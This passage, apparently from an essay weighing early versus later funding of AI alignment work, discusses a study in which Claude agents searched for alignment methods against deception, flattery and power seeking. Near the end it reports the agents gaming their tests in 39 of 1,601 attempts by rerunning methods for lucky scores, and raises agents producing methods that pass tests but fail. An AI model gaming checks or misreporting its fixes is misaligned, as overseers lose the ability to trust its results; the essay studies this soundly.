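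Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that had one. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the humans. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting from a human idea did not help the agents. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the humans.

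These results give some support to the case for waiting to donate. Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that a capable tool AI might make earlier work on Friendliness obsolete, and in this work AI did in hours what might have taken people weeks. Money saved in 2013 could now pay for far more research of this kind.

However, the agents relied heavily on work that people had already done. On flattery, 98% of their methods followed an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% belonged to a family of methods derived from learning from human feedback. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run, the agents closed about 21% of the gap instead of 29%. That was a single comparison, and it probably understates how much the agents relied on earlier research, since Claude would have learned much of the literature in training.

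The agents also needed tests, built by people, to check whether a method had worked. Most of the tests, like the methods, date from 2023 or later, when researchers had capable language models to examine. The study therefore shows that groundwork mattered, but it is poor evidence that the mathematics of 2013 did. The best case for starting that early is that it takes years to train researchers and build a field. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from this field-building, and he thought MIRI's programme was less useful for it than other alignment research.

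Chen and colleagues tried something closer to the problem that worried Yudkowsky, in which a weaker AI helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally capable, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen with a much larger gap.

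Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to hide the cheating. A more capable and less honest agent might produce alignment methods that pass every test but don't work.

It now makes sense to leave much of the search for solutions to AI when people can already measure the problem. Waiting is riskier for failures that nobody has a test for, or that appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. People would first have to work out what to look for, and then whether they could trust an AI's report that it had fixed the problem.
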